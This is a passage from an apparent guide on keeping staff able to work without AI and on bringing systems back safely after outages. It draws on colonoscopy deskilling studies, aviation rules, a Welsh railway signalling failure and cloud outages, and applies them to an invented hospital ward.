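The message about bed 12 helps only if the nurse reading it can still recognise that a heart rate of 88 the day after an operation could mean a bleed. A nurse who has left that judgement to the AI for two years may struggle to make it.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes over routine work and leaves people to deal with abnormal situations, even though the routine work was what kept them able to do so. A nurse who assesses 20 patients a night sees, over time, hundreds of ordinary recoveries and a few that go wrong. If the AI does most of the assessing, the nurse learns less from both, but still has to assess patients without it when a storm takes it offline.

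*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill a person once had because an automated system now does the work. It differs from the loss of awareness that Endsley and Kiris measured and from *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated aid's output or to assume all is well when it raises no alert. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) treats these as separate problems. They need separate remedies, because a better handover message can restore awareness in minutes but can't restore a skill.

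### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most discussed evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such an AI in late 2021. A trial at the centres switched the AI on or off by date, so their doctors still did many procedures without it. The study compared unaided procedures from about the three months before the AI arrived with those from about the three months after. It left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change, while the doctors got used to the AI.

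The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 unaided procedures (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 unaided procedures (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex gave an odds ratio of 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), which would lower a 28.4% chance of detection to about 21.5%.

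The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures when the AI was on. That was more than they found without it in the same months, but no more than they had found before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may have overstated AI's benefit because they compared it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse.

### Objections to the study

Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The analysis adjusted for age and sex but split age only into under 60 and 60 or over, so it could miss differences within each group. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, expects some distortion to remain. Zhou also objects that the study has no data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out, which matters because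 doctors who hurry find fewer adenomas.

Those times would have been especially useful because the centres' work changed during the study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382. This may have changed both the pace of work and the kind of patient, and Budzyń and colleagues list it as a possible source of bias.

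The study's other outcomes did not fall significantly, but this is weaker evidence against a loss of skill than critics suggest. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) calls the results difficult to reconcile with a genuine loss of skill. However, the average number of adenomas per procedure fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed level at about 0.06 per procedure, but they were so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

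A more serious weakness is that much of the fall came from a few doctors. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that chance could explain. People with unusually high results in one period tend to have more ordinary ones in the next, even if nothing else changes. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could explain the large falls at the two centres that started with the highest rates.

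The journal later printed several letters about the study, with a reply from three of its authors. In the reply, the three described the study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for trials to find out whether the effect is real. They did not mention withdrawal times.

Even if the fall is real, lack of practice is unlikely to have caused it. The doctors did almost half of their later procedures without AI, and three months is a short time to forget a skill after an average of 28 years' experience. A change in attention seems more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less focused when it is off, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping them. If attention is the problem, scheduling more unaided work may not solve it, because these doctors were already doing plenty.

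### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

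| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12), which is consistent with a modest fall but not with one as large as the Polish estimate. This comparison is only rough because the two studies counted different growths. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few procedures in the last phase.

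Pedersen and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, so the effect may fade once people know that the AI is gone for good. This is only partly reassuring for outage planning, because an outage interrupts regular use of the AI and so resembles the Polish situation more than the Norwegian one.

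*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports on a Japanese study that followed 53 doctors for three years. Doctors who already found many adenomas kept improving in procedures they did without the AI, while the others showed no significant change. The three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a loss of skill caused by the AI. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the study's researchers say they found no evidence of deskilling but urge caution.

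Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on AI and doctors' reasoning and concluded that existing studies don't establish how large or lasting such losses are. A hospital therefore can't assume that its own staff would show the 6-point drop found in the Polish study. This uncertainty is a reason to measure how well they work without AI, which the colonoscopy studies show is feasible.

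### Pilots and a firm without its accounting system

People in aviation have worried about the same problem for longer. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that those who relied on automation kept their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Margondai and colleagues list the weaker skills as keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Nurses may follow the same pattern. After two years with the AI, they could probably still take a pulse correctly, but they might be slower to notice which of 20 patients had a worrying pulse.

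Recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted the quality of a manual landing approach better than total flight experience did. The study was observational, so pilots who were good at manual flying may have chosen to do more of it.

A whole organisation can also lose a skill. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) studied a firm that lost an automated accounting system. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, cites their work in arguing that removing an automated system does not bring back the human ability it displaced. By then the organisation may lack skilled staff, unwritten know-how and confidence in its own judgement. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to check, before a contract ends, that somebody could still do the work.

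Research on older tools gives some grounds for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They leave open whether AI that does the reasoning itself will have a different effect.

### Staff who never learned the skill

Staff who start work after the AI is introduced may perform well with it from the first day and never learn to work without it. They need full training, because a refresher course can only revive skills that people once had. Comparing their performance with their own earlier results would not reveal the gap, since they have no earlier results from working without the AI.

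Staff turnover can be a larger problem than nurses forgetting how to work without the AI. If a fifth of a ward's nurses leave and are replaced each year, then five years after the AI is introduced, about two-thirds of the nurses will have arrived since its introduction. The ward could then have lost much of its ability to work without the AI, even though no nurse had forgotten anything.

Experiments suggest that how people use AI affects what they learn. When people learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI help, their results varied with how they used it (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people practised arithmetic with fractions, most of them with an AI assistant that gave full answers only on request. Some participants saw regular feedback on how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their learning.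 This feedback roughly halved the odds of their requesting a full answer, and they did better on a later test without AI. Awarding points for working alone had no detectable effect.

This was a short online exercise, so it doesn't show what people would retain after six months on a ward. It does suggest a simple feature for a training period. The screen could show a new nurse the message, "You opened the AI's score before writing your own assessment for 18 of 20 patients." Blocking the AI's answers is an alternative, but Maier and colleagues cite evidence that this can demotivate weaker learners and that people find ways around it.

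### Why a better AI can leave weaker staff

Managers who let skills fade are not necessarily careless. Gan and Gan show this with a model in which staff and an automated checker look for errors together. Both supply evidence, and the amounts add up. With false alarms fixed at 5%, the share of errors they detect is

Φ(√(0.25 + *K* + *G*) − 1.645)

Here 0.25 is the evidence available to people without special training, *K* is the staff's skill and *G* is the checker's contribution, which is zero during an outage. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The table shows how much one extra unit of skill is worth under this formula.

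| Checker | Detection with skill of 0.48 | Detection with skill of 1.48 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, working (*G* = 2.25) | 53% | 64% | 10 points |
| Strong, working (*G* = 16) | 99.3% | 99.5% | 0.2 points |
| Not working (*G* = 0) | 21% | 37% | 16 points |

While the strong checker works, extra skill adds almost nothing, so an organisation weighing costs and benefits has little reason to pay for practice. Gan and Gan calculated how much skill an organisation would choose to keep if it bore the full harm of every missed error and foresaw the loss of skill. The outage figures in the next table are for outages that follow a long period of normal operation.

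| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while it works | When it first fails | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| More informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Over a long mix of normal operation and outages, the organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors (8.8%) than the one with the weakest checker (15.0%). But at the start of an outage, the organisation with the best checker misses almost four errors in five. The recovery in the last column comes from new training, which would not help a ward whose outage lasts only one night.

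These results are simulated, and the size of the effect depends on invented costs and rates. The argument also holds only if the checker and the staff are substitutes, but some tools make expertise more valuable, for example by showing an expert details that a novice couldn't interpret. The model assumes that errors are equally common at all times. If a storm causes an outage and also brings in more sick patients, a plan based on the average will keep too little skill in reserve.

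An organisation can avoid the problem by setting a minimum for unaided detection, regardless of the average. In the simulation, requiring staff to be able to detect at least half of all errors at any time cost nothing extra with the two weaker checkers and about 15% more with the best one. Anyone approving a more accurate AI should therefore ask what share of errors staff will be able to detect without it, because the improvement may lead managers to cut practice.

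Staff can also catch more problems during an outage by accepting more false alarms. Increasing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% raises detection at the best-equipped organisation from 21.5% to 50.6%, even if staff are no more skilled. On a ward with 40 mostly stable patients, that would mean about eight unnecessary second checks per round instead of two. Nurses are short of time in an outage, so the hospital would have to plan staffing for the extra checks.

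### How much skill to hold in reserve

A promise to retrain staff after the AI fails doesn't cover the time until the training takes effect. Suppose the work requires a skill level of 1, people without practice lose 10% of their skill each month, and new training first helps four months after the failure. Staff who start at 1 fall to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 before any help arrives. To have 1 left in the last of those months, they need to start at

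1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

From there they fall to 1.235, 1.111 and 1. In general, if a share *q* of the skill survives each period and training takes *L* periods, the starting level has to be the required level divided by *q*^(*L* − 1). The table shows how quickly the starting level grows.

| Skill lost per month | Training takes 2 months | 4 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.76 |
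| 10% | 1.11 | 1.37 | 3.19 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 | 11.6 |

A level of 11.6 is very hard to reach. An organisation in that position needs another backup, more frequent practice, or trained people it can borrow quickly.

The 10% loss is only Gan and Gan's example, and nobody has measured the rate for nurses who work with a monitoring AI. The rule is also too strict if manual work during the outage keeps people in practice, or if trainees are already due to finish training. The rule matters most when the AI is unavailable for months, for example because the supplier goes bankrupt or a regulator withdraws the product.

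The same arithmetic helps to decide how often staff should practise. If nurses lose 10% of their skill each month and practise every three months, they need to finish each session at 1.372 times the required skill level to still meet it just before the next. With monthly practice, 1.11 times is enough.

### Which skills are worth keeping

No ward can practise everything. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Chehade says that fifteen or twenty years later they no longer need to, because the technology can handle many of those complications.

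That is a good argument against preserving old skills out of habit, but it applies only where the new method can deal with its own failures. A remote AI can't deal with a failed mobile link. Nurses on the invented ward should keep the skills that the paper rounds depend on, including measuring vital signs by hand, spotting a dangerous trend and deciding whom to see first. They don't need to memorise a scoring formula if the hospital prints it on the sheet.

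### The price of switching the AI off

Staff get the most realistic practice by doing their ordinary work with the AI off. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the title *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recommend scheduling practice without AI, either in routine work or in simulation. If it is done in routine work, patients on those days lose whatever benefit the AI would have given them.

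In colonoscopy that benefit is uncertain. Zhou cites a review that pooled 44 randomised trials, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. At those rates, a doctor who does 300 procedures a year and works unaided in 30 of them would miss adenomas in two or three more patients a year. Most of the extra growths that AI finds are small, though, and nobody has yet shown that finding them prevents cancer deaths.

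In other studies, AI gave doctors little or no benefit, so they would lose little without it. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the AI. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial at centres that already found many adenomas, reported no significant rise in the share of patients found to have one. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest that AI draws attention to trivial growths, because the Japanese doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients without it and 0.7% with it. The Japanese researchers reply that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged 2 cm across, so doctors would hardly need AI to see them. They think the patient groups probably differed in ways they hadn't measured.

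The people who most need unaided practice may also be the ones whose performance drops most without AI. In Norway, AI raised the less experienced doctors' detection rate by almost 8 points. A hospital could protect patients by having an experienced colleague watch these doctors' unaided procedures, but this would take up a second doctor's time.

Suppose that in the invented ward, the AI leads nurses to 90% of deteriorating patients. Without it, nurses who regularly practise working unaided catch 70%, and nurses who don't catch 40%. The ward has 360 such patients a year. If it switches the AI off for 5% of shifts to give nurses practice, 18 patients will deteriorate during those shifts, and the nurses will miss between three and four whom the AI would have found. If that practice keeps the nurses at 70% instead of 40%, they will catch 30 more of every 100 patients who deteriorate during outages.

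| Share of time nurses work alone in outages | Extra patients caught in outages | Patients lost to practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| 3.3% | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 13% | 14 | 3.6 |

Fully switching off an AI warning system is seldom the best choice. If outages are rare, doing so on a live ward does more harm than good. If the outage rate is as high as 13%, nurses already do more work without the AI than the programme would give them, so the hospital mainly has to record that work and make sure every nurse gets some.

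A nurse can practise assessing patients while the AI is still running. Before looking at the AI's scores, the nurse writes down which of the 20 patients seem most at risk and why, then compares the two lists. Urgent alerts still come through, so the exercise adds almost no risk for patients. The comparison also gives the nurse immediate feedback, which an ordinary shift without AI would not.

Practising with the AI as a backup doesn't train the attention that staff need when they work without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. The ward therefore also needs drills on recorded cases without AI alerts.

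### Practice minimums in reactors and cockpits

Two US industries set minimums in law. Gan and Gan summarise the rules.

| | Nuclear reactor operators | Airline pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter | Three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days |
| If they fall short | 40 hours of the role under supervision before they resume | They may not serve as a pilot until they requalify |
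| Tests and drills | An operating test every year, and yearly practice of specified abnormal events | Separate rules apply |

The reactor rule amounts to 56 or 60 hours a quarter. This adds little work for someone who works in the control room anyway, but it takes more than a tenth of the working time of a manager or trainer who wants to stay qualified as a reserve.

Counting pilots' hours or landings doesn't ensure that they practise flying without automation. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient in manual flight and was poorly placed to find out how often they flew manually. A hospital should likewise count the assessments nurses make before seeing the AI's answer and the drills they do without the AI, not only their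 shifts on the ward.

There may be no legal minimum for keeping AI users competent to work without the AI. Gan and Gan note that the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't specify how those people should stay competent once the AI does the routine work. The hospital has to set its own minimum, preferably a result that staff must achieve and not just a number of hours.

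### Testing people without the AI

The test can use printed charts of past patients whose outcomes are known. Each nurse gets 40 charts they haven't seen before, half from patients who later deteriorated, and marks the patients they think need a doctor. The hospital has to count false alarms as well as misses. It should report these results separately from the ward's results with AI, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend for clinical work in general.

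Forty charts are too few to judge one nurse. If a nurse recognises 14 of 20 deteriorating patients, the score is 70%, with a margin of error of about 20 points. If 20 nurses take the test, the ward's average has a margin of 4 or 5 points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 70% to 60%. The hospital should use individual scores to offer extra practice, and the average to decide whether the programme is working.

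Charts leave out what a nurse notices at the bedside, such as grey skin or confusion. Nurses who are given a chart also know that something may be wrong, so they are more alert than they would be at four in the morning. A drill with a stopwatch, a torch and the real paper sheets would test more of the job than charts do.

If the ward has 20 nurses, its programme might cost this much.

| Activity | How often | Staff hours a year |
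|---|---|---|
| Rank patients before seeing the AI's scores | Monthly, 15 minutes | 60 |
| Drill on recorded cases, on paper | Every three months, 2 hours | 160 |
| Chart test | Twice a year, 1 hour, plus 20 hours a year to prepare | 60 |
| Supervised shift after missing the minimum | Two nurses a year, 12 hours each | 24 |

The total is 304 hours, or less than a fifth of a full-time nurse's year. New nurses would need more, because they have to learn the paper method before they start to rely on the AI. Many staff might welcome the time. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians said they worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

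A short-staffed ward will be tempted to cancel the drills first, because skipping them seems to do no harm. The hospital can guard against this by putting drills on the rota as working time and showing whoever plans the night shifts the date of each nurse's last drill. That person can then avoid putting two nurses on the same night if neither has practised in the past three months.

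## Returning to normal operation after an outage

The moment when power and the network link return to a ward is risky. The monitoring system may have restarted without some of its settings, its recent readings or the correct time, even though its screen is green. Tired nurses will want to put away their paper sheets and stop the rounds that would have caught the system's mistakes.

### The railway that lost its speed limits

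The Cambrian Coast line in Wales has no lineside signals. A control centre radios each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed. In October 2017, seven temporary speed limits were meant to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, explains how those limits were lost after a computer restarted. The system did not use AI, but any computer that restarts can fail in the same way.

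At about 23:10 on 19 October, the computer that sends data to the trains restarted itself. Its designers intended such restarts as a safe response to conflicting train permissions, and they happened 10 to 12 times a year. Each restart wiped the temporary limits from the computer's memory, and a second computer was supposed to send them again. This time the second computer didn't, probably because its database was corrupted.

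Before they let trains run, the signallers checked that the limits had been reloaded by comparing those on a screen with a printed list. All seven limits appeared with green flags, and the button for resuming service was active. But the program that should have reloaded the limits also updated the screen. It had stopped, so the screen still showed the limits from before the restart.

Service resumed at about 23:19. The next morning, three trains used the line and their drivers reported no problems. At about 10:02 a fourth train went through a 30 km/h limit at about 80 km/h, and its driver reported a fault. Nobody was hurt.

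Several more restarts failed to restore the limits. Staff then deleted the database and re-entered the limits, and a test train ran slowly along the line while its driver confirmed that the limits appeared in the cab. Normal operation resumed at 15:50. During the repair, staff lost logs that could have confirmed the cause, so a hospital should copy its logs before anyone clears or restarts anything.

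The test train was a better check than the screen because it showed what the trains were receiving. The control centre later required staff to follow every automatic restart with a second, deliberate one and to verify the limits with a separate data logger. Stewart (2024), of Britain's rail regulator, reports a more lasting repair. Since May 2022, the computer has kept the limits in memory that survives a restart. A French line with similar equipment already had such memory, but the supplier had considered it unnecessary in Wales because the signallers checked the screen.

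### The steps back to normal

The invented ward could use this sequence.

| Step | What the ward does | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that power and link are stable | Waits until both have worked for 30 minutes | The system fails again after the rounds have stopped |
| 2. Verify settings and model version | Reads them from the gateway and compares them with a printed list | The model uses the wrong alarm limits |
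| 3. Check the clocks | Compares the gateway and sensors with a reliable clock | Readings appear in the wrong order |
| 4. Fill gaps in the record | Uploads stored readings with their measurement times | The model misses changes during the outage |
| 5. Enter what people did by hand | Types in checks, treatments and bed changes | The model misreads a treated patient |
| 6. Run test cases | Sends the fictitious patients' readings through to the pager | Alerts still don't reach anyone |
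| 7. Return authority in stages | Lets the AI raise alarms first and replace rounds later | One missed fault affects all 40 patients |

If a wrong clock prevents the gateway from connecting, the clock has to come first.

Staff should check the settings on the gateway itself, because the ward's screen gets its settings from the supplier's server. Suppose a doctor lowered the heart-rate limit for bed 12 from 130 to 110 after surgery. The gateway may restart with 130 while the screen still shows 110. The supplier may also have updated the model during the outage. If the version isn't the one the hospital approved, the ward should stay on its fallback.

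A device should keep its stored readings until it receives confirmation that the upload succeeded, as *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* recommends. Otherwise, if the link fails partway through the upload, the device can delete the only copy.

At 19 checks an hour, an eight-hour outage produces 152 paper entries, which take about two and a half hours to type at one minute each. The nurses could first enter the latest check for each patient, which takes 40 minutes, along with any treatments and bed changes. For the patient in bed 12, they also need to enter an earlier reading. If the model restarts without any history, this patient's heart rate of 115 is below the default limit and shows no trend, but adding the reading of 75 from three hours before shows the rise. Without an entry for a transfusion, a falling heart rate could look like a recovery without treatment.

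The ward's AI can start raising alarms as soon as the test alert reaches the pager, because an extra alarm does little harm while rounds continue. It can then take over from the rounds for the 20 low-risk patients if their readings are fresh. That leaves 42 minutes of checks an hour, which the two nurses can just manage in their 50 available minutes. After another hour without faults, the AI can take over for the other patients. At the waterworks, where the AI acts by itself, it could first suggest chlorine doses to an operator, then adjust the dose within 10%, and finally regain full control.

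One named person should approve each stage and write down the time.

### A link that keeps coming and going

If the link is unstable, a system that returns to the remote model after one successful call, as the solar telescope's does, can switch rapidly between modes.

Suppose the ward's gateway tests the link once a minute and switches to the local model after three failed tests in a row. During a storm, the link fails for five minutes, works for five, and repeats this pattern for three hours before it settles. The table compares two rules for switching back, from the first failure until the link has been stable for 30 minutes.

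| | Return after one success | Return after 30 stable minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of mode | 36 | 2 |
| Time with no working model | 45 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Time on the local model | 54 minutes | 3 hours 23 minutes |
| Time on the remote model | 1 hour 46 minutes | None |

After each failure, the ward has no working model until the gateway detects the problem, which takes about two and a half minutes on average. With the quick rule, this happens 18 times. With the slow rule, the ward loses 1 hour 46 minutes of the better model, but most of that time is in spells of under five minutes, too short for more than one set of readings. The loss that matters most is the last half hour, when the link was already steady.

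Engineers call the use of different thresholds for entering and leaving a mode *hysteresis*. For example, a thermostat may turn the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. Similarly, if the ward starts paper rounds when 149 minutes of battery remain, it should stop them only when the battery is back to, say, 180 minutes and the mains power is stable. With a single threshold, a few minutes of charging could cancel the rounds and the next power cut could restart them.

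The right waiting time depends on how long the link usually works between failures, according to its log. If a bad link fails at random after ten working minutes on average, a 30-minute wait would bring the ward back too early after 5% (e⁻³) of working spells. Waiting an hour lowers this to 0.25%, but keeps the ward on its fallback for longer. A limit on the number of returns is also useful. After the third return in one night, for example, the gateway could stay on the local model until a person approves another.

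### Old alerts and repeated requests

An outage also leaves a backlog of messages. After three hours without a link, the gateway may hold 36 readings for each of 40 patients. If the remote model processes the oldest first and sends alerts as usual, a nurse may run to a patient who had trouble at 3 a.m. and has since recovered, while readings that show a new emergency are still in the queue.

Software that processes data *k* times as fast as they arrive needs *B*/(*k* − 1) hours to clear a backlog of *B* hours. A three-hour backlog takes 20 minutes to clear at ten times the arrival rate, but 15 hours at 1.2 times. The model should therefore score the newest readings first, then the backlog. Alerts from old readings should go in a list that shows when each reading was taken, and should not page staff. If a patient with an old alert has no newer reading, a nurse should check that patient immediately.

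Email is a poor channel for urgent alerts because messages can still be delayed after an outage ends. After Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026, Fortune's *Microsoft’s Outlook outage didn’t end when it was fixed* (2026) reported that a backlog of retried emails can take hours to days to clear.

Extra computing capacity can shorten the queue, but it may not be available. After an outage in March 2023, Datadog, which monitors other companies' software, had to expand its systems to process buffered data. According to Datadog's *2023-03-08 Incident* (2023), the expansion stopped at its cloud provider's limit of 15,500 machines. The limit was documented, but Datadog had not checked it beforehand.

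Repeated requests can keep a service overloaded even after engineers repair the original fault. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern *metastable failure*. Suppose 1,000 wards each have a gateway that sends the supplier's service one request a minute, and the service can handle 1,200. If a gateway gets no answer within a minute, it resends the request, up to three times. After a short outage, the queue is so long that every answer takes more than a minute. Each request therefore goes out four times, and 4,000 arrive every minute. The service works at full speed, but mostly on requests that have already timed out. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes the same result in a single server, whose useful work stays near zero long after the original disturbance ends.

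Limiting retries to a tenth of normal traffic would reduce the load to 1,100 requests a minute, and the queue would slowly shrink. Discarding expired requests would clear it faster. Each gateway should also wait longer after every failed attempt and add a random delay, so that 1,000 wards don't all reconnect in the same second.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) studies 22 metastable failures in detail, found by searching hundreds of public incident reports. Retries kept more than half of them going. The failures most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and in over 55% of cases engineers recovered partly by reducing the load directly, for example by rejecting requests. These figures come from outages serious enough for a public report, and the researchers sometimes had to infer the mechanism from incomplete accounts.

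Huang and colleagues also explain that operators accept the risk because it saves money every day. A database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90% of them. If the cache restarts empty, all 3,000 requests go to the database, ten times the load it can handle.

### A three-hour fault and a fourteen-hour outage

The outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, on 19 and 20 October 2025 shows how long this kind of recovery can take. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that the original fault made a widely used database unreachable for just under three hours, from 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. The wider disruption lasted almost twelve hours longer, until 2:20 p.m., and some customers' data systems were not back until the next morning.

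While the database was down, the software that manages AWS's physical servers gradually lost its registrations for them. When the database returned, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that renewals timed out before it could finish them, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting new work and restarting selected machines, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 a.m. every server was registered again.

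That recovery created the next backlog. New virtual servers started before their network settings arrived, so they alternately failed and passed automatic health checks. The checking system repeatedly removed capacity and restored it, which overloaded the system and led it to remove even more. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off automatic removal, and they turned it back on only after the servers had recovered. They relaxed the limits on new work gradually, over about two and a half hours. In one service, they prioritized requests that needed an immediate answer over background work, much as the ward should prioritize current readings over old ones.

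The original fault occurred when old settings replaced new ones. A delayed program had checked that its list of network addresses was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the list, another program had installed a newer one. A clean-up process then deleted the old list, leaving no addresses. A gateway could cause a similar fault if it reconnects and overwrites an alarm limit that a doctor set at 5 a.m. with one from 2 a.m. The software should compare versions at the moment it saves the change.

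### Outage data in systems that keep learning

Some AI systems update themselves from new data, so an outage can affect their decisions after other systems have recovered. If the data pipeline repeats a heart rate of 82 for hours while a patient bleeds, the model may learn that a steady heart rate precedes a collapse. The safest default is to pause learning when the outage starts, keep a copy of the model from before it, and resume only after staff have separated the valid data from the invalid.

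*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* draws on three trials of health apps whose algorithms learned during use. In HeartSteps, which encouraged physical activity, step counts sometimes arrived late and the algorithm used estimates instead. The system didn't log the estimates, and the real counts later overwrote them, so researchers could no longer reconstruct why the algorithm had made its decisions. The paper recommends storing estimates separately and never replacing them with the late data.

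For the ward, the rules might be as follows.

| Data from the outage | Use for learning | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated or estimated readings | Exclude | The value the model used, and that it was not a measurement |
| Real readings that arrived late | Include | Times of measurement and arrival |
| Readings from paper rounds | Include after a check for typing errors | That a nurse took them by hand |
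| Patients with no recorded outcome | Exclude until someone checks their notes | That the outcome is unknown, not "no deterioration" |
| Decisions by the fallback | Keep separate from the AI's decisions | Which fallback made them, and its version |

Excluding the whole outage would be simpler, but it could remove some of the most useful cases. If patients are twice as likely to deteriorate during outages, the model would lose almost a quarter of its examples of deterioration, including many from storms. Outcomes from the outage are also informative because no AI alert changed the patients' care, although the nurses' extra rounds may have.

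The record should include the software version even when the fault seems minor. In MiWaves, an app to help young adults reduce cannabis use, developers found that the algorithm was using the wrong time of day. They corrected the error during the trial and gave the new version its own number, so researchers could tell which decisions came from the faulty one. In Oralytics, which encouraged toothbrushing, the fallback chose at random, with equal probability, whether to send a prompt. That method is reasonable for toothbrushing reminders but not for alarms on a ward.

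Before learning resumes, the team can rerun the last update from the stored data and compare the result with the model in use. The Oralytics and MiWaves teams did this after every update. A mismatch would mean the records are incomplete or the model has changed in a way nobody logged. Either way, the ward should go back to the copy from before the outage.

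## Testing the degraded modes and approving the system for use

The battery budget, the time limits and the order of the paper rounds are predictions about what equipment and people will do. The hospital can check them by causing failures on purpose, which engineers call *fault injection*. If the gateway's clock resets when its battery runs flat, it is better to discover this in a daytime test with a technician present than during a storm at night.

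Each test needs an expected result, a time limit and an observer, all written down beforehand. Otherwise, people tend to accept whatever happens as roughly what they expected. The invented ward could start with these single faults, using a spare gateway and the fictitious patient in bed 41.

| What the tester does | What should happen | Time limit | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts mains power to the gateway | Local model runs on battery and the screen shows the time left | 5 minutes to show it, 3 h 16 min of running | Technician |
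| Disconnects the antenna | Local model takes over and labels its alerts | 4 minutes | Nurse with a pager |
| Delays every message on the link by 30 minutes | Local model takes over and stays in charge | 4 minutes, then watch for 90 | Technician |
| Freezes the heart rate in bed 41 but keeps sending new timestamps | Bed shows "not monitored" | 40 minutes | Nurse at the screen |
| Sets the gateway's clock back a day | Gateway flags the readings and leaves them out of the scores | 5 minutes | Technician |
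| Stops the local model but leaves its computer on | Watchdog restarts it and notifies staff | 12 minutes | Nurse with a pager |
| Switches off the separate checker | Outside service telephones the ward | 10 minutes | Nurse at the desk |

The delay test has to run for 90 minutes to check that late heartbeats don't trigger a switch back to the remote model. The remote service's heartbeats stop for 30 minutes, then arrive once a minute again, each 30 minutes late. A gateway that only counts heartbeats would classify the link as stable after an hour of them and return to the remote model, and every alert would then be at least 30 minutes late.

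Nurses observe several of the tests because a technician's log may show that the system sent an alert even though the pager stayed silent. Switching off a connection in software usually produces an immediate error, while a bad link may lose messages without reporting an error and leave the program waiting, so the ward should test both. Battery age also affects the results, since a new battery will pass a test that a three-year-old one would fail.

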